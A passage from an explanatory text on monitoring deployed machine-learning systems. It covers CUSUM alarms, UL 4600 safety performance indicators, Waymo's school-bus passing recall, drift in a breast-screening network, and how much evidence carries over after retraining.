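At a miss rate of 1%, 100 labelled cases contain on average one miss and 99 detections. Together these lower the score by 31 points, so it usually stays near zero. At 2%, 100 cases raise the score by 38 points on average. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the score is at zero, the alarm comes after about 700 labelled cases on average. This is somewhat sooner than if the score climbed steadily by 38 points per 100 cases, because the score cannot go below zero. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once in 12,000 cases. Raising the threshold to 414 halves the false alarms but increases the average delay to about 890 cases.

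At 100 labelled cases a week, collecting 700 takes seven weeks, plus the wait for labels to arrive. Only cases where the target was present count towards the total. If one image in 100 contains an aircraft, the engineers have to search about 70,000 random images to find 700 with aircraft. Errors in consecutive images are correlated, so it is safer to count encounters than images.

### UL 4600's safety performance indicators

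A manufacturer also has to decide in advance what an alarm would mean. Under UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products, it does this in a safety case. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, and the claims together support the conclusion that the product is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one of these claims. If the measurement breaches the threshold, the claim is false as written.

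This makes the indicator stricter than an ordinary measure of performance. A company's cars might have fewer crashes per mile each year even though a claim about one dangerous situation is false. An indicator can also test an assumption about people, for example that a pilot takes over within five seconds of an alarm in 99% of cases.

When an indicator breaches its threshold, the manufacturer has to change the product, restrict its use, or weaken the claim and show that the rest of the argument still holds. UL 4600 leaves the choice of claims and thresholds to the manufacturer, so if a company omits a claim that is hard to support, no indicator will track it.

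### Waymo and the stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the local station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month.

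The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency estimated that Waymo's vehicles drove about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025). Its cars had long had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The report does not attribute the fault to a neural network.

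It is hard to tell whether Waymo or the school district in Austin, Texas, first noticed the pattern of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Waymo's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rising rate of such events. The district had independent evidence from cameras, which all 519 of its buses had carried since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the district's lawyers.

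An indicator based on crashes would not have detected the fault, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. When parents complained, Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Even if that figure is right, it is about injuries and does not show whether the cars stop for school buses.

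Waymo has not published the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which its car passed while the stop arm was extended, which would have been the right indicator. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) includes the closest available figure to a denominator, a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

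Suppose the whole fleet had 3,000 encounters a week and the safety case claimed at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the expected number of illegal passes in four weeks would be at most about 1.2, and the chance of six or more would be at most about 0.15%. At the district's average, Austin's buses alone would record six in that time. Under these assumptions, four weeks of footage from one city would have been enough to reject the claim.

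The indicator should count every illegal pass, whatever its cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it described, fewer than the 19 passes Austin had recorded by late November. That fault involved cars that stopped for the bus and then drove on, but the district's transport director said some cars had not stopped at all. A count limited to that fault would probably have missed those cases.

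### What happened after the software change

Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the software and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, in which the company assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. But violations continued after the update was complete, and the total reached 24 by mid-January according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Blad.

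Those five extra violations are too few to show whether the update helped. If holidays left about five school weeks between the district's letter and mid-January, the old average of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight violations. Even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger by early March, when The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets since August. At the old rate, the seven weeks since mid-January would have added about ten. This comparison assumes that Waymo's cars met as many school buses as before and that the two sources counted the same way.

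At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out, and was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

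Here the remote assistant consulted as a fallback was wrong, and the car's initial response was right. If Waymo had used the assistant's answers as labels, its records would have shown no error. The evidence of the error came from the cameras on the bus. A complete safety case for such a fleet would need a separate indicator for how often remote assistants are wrong.

Five human drivers passed the same bus on the same occasion. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before it decided on a recall. A fair comparison would need the number of school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter. A police official for the school district told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas a software fault remains in every car running that release until the company fixes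 it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. In Austin, most cases seem to have come before that, since the district had recorded 19 of its 25 by 20 November 2025. NHTSA is therefore probably counting incidents that happened in other cities or led to no ticket.

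### Performance drift in medical imaging

A hospital has no continuous recording that shows whether a network's output was right, and the correct diagnosis may take years to emerge. The United Kingdom invites women for breast screening every three years. If both the network and the human readers miss a tumour, the patient may find out only when symptoms appear between screenings. Doctors call a cancer found this way an interval cancer.

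In 2023, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues published a test of a commercial screening network on past images from 55,916 women in one British region. At its preset threshold, the network would have recalled 48% of the women for further examination. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced this to 13%, compared with the 5% recalled by the screening service itself. A software upgrade on the X-ray machines then changed the images they produced, and the network's recall rate roughly tripled even though the network was the same.

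A hospital can calculate its recall rate without waiting for diagnoses, so it could have detected this change very quickly. Out of 100 women, a network with a recall rate of 13% would normally call back between about 6 and 20, or about 39 if the rate tripled. The region screened about 70 women per working day, so two days of records would have been enough. Cancer had not suddenly become three times as common, so most of the additional recalls must have been false alarms.

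A rise in missed cancers would take much longer to confirm. The data contained 441 cancers from three years of screening, 303 found at screening and 138 interval cancers. At that rate, collecting the 700 cases that the cumulative sum test needs on average would take almost five years. Counting only cancers found at screening would be faster but would overstate the share of cancers the network detects. After adjustment for each version of the machines' software, the network flagged 91% of those cancers but only 34% of the interval cancers.

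Changes in the images do not always reduce accuracy. In experiments that Ali Kore and colleagues reported in 2024, statistical tests detected a change in chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 first appeared, but the network's measured performance stayed about the same. The tests' sensitivity also depended heavily on how many images they compared. A drift alarm is therefore weak evidence by itself that accuracy has fallen, but it is a good reason to collect labels.

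Accuracy can also fall without any visible change in the images, for example if doctors start treating a finding they previously ignored. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends that aviation monitor input data and model outputs for departures from the behaviour seen in training. This would detect a change like the mammography upgrade, but not a change in the correct answer to the same image. To detect that, someone has to check whether the model's answers are still correct.

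### When an indicator fails

The quickest response is to restrict the operating range. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have prevented nearly all encounters with school buses, but it would also have removed more than eight hours of service each school day. Waymo declined, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

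A narrower restriction disrupts service less but requires engineers to know which conditions cause the failure. A hospital could stop using the screening network on upgraded X-ray machines and continue using it on the others. An airline could stop using a taxiing network in the afternoon if shadows caused the network's errors. If the errors have no common cause that the system can detect, the only safe restriction may be to switch the network off.

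The manufacturer then has to find and correct the cause, which may not require retraining. The screening network needed a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray machines' software. Waymo changed its software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the road.

A correction needs its own verification under realistic conditions. Waymo says it validated its update in the six days between the decision and the first installation. In early December, it also brought two cars to a car park in Austin, where the district provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. A test in a car park can show whether a car recognises different designs of bus, but it doesn't reproduce the traffic around a bus on a busy street, and the fault in the August release depended on predictions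 about other vehicles.

### Evidence after retraining

Retraining a network can change every weight in it, so inputs that used to produce correct outputs may produce wrong ones. Suppose the old network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images. The retrained network corrects 60 of these errors but makes 40 new ones, so it is wrong on 80. Although it makes fewer errors overall, it may be more dangerous if the 40 new errors are all on images of aircraft at close range.

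Waymo's August release shows that other software changes can have the same effect. The features that keep cars from blocking buses had caused no known problem of this kind until the company changed a different part of the software. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release, but those miles were driven with earlier versions of the software and could not show how the old features would interact with the new predictions.

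Some evidence about a network remains useful after retraining, but much of it depends on the exact weights.

| Evidence about the old network | What the retrained network needs |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ODD and requirements | A review, and changes if the operation has changed |
| Tests of the code that runs the network | Little new work if the code and the network's structure are the same |
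| Results on the test set | New measurements, with new images if the old failures guided the retraining |
| Formal proofs | A new run of the verifier |
| Conformal margins | New calibration, because the errors have changed |
| Stored activation patterns or boxes | New patterns or boxes from the new internal values |
| Failure-free hours in service | New hours, or an argument that the old ones still apply |

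A manufacturer could support the argument about old hours by running both networks on the same images and measuring how often they disagree. Whenever the new network is wrong, either the old network is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$p_{new} \leq p_{old} + d$$

where $p_{new}$ and $p_{old}$ are the two error rates and $d$ is the rate of disagreement. If the networks agree on 30,000 independent images, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that $d$ is below one in 10,000. The new network's error rate can then be only slightly higher than the old one's.

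But retraining is meant to change some outputs, and the more it changes, the less engineers can infer from the old network's record. If the old network is wrong once in 100,000 images and the new one disagrees with it on 1% of them, the formula guarantees only that the new error rate is at most about 1%. To show that the new network is as good as the old one, engineers have to label the images on which the two disagree to find out which was right.

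Aviation has no settled procedure for updating a certified network with data from service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA's two joint reports with Daedalean left changes after certification for later work. The paper proposes adding an operations phase to the W-shaped process, in which engineers repeatedly re-evaluate and improve the network using data from service. The FDA's change control plans already let a manufacturer agree in advance on the tests for later versions.

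Updating a network frequently makes it harder to collect enough evidence from service. At DAL C, a fleet of 100 aircraft would need about a year to show by testing alone that a network meets the permitted failure rate. If the manufacturer retrained the network every six months and could not carry over the old hours, it would replace each version after only half the required hours.
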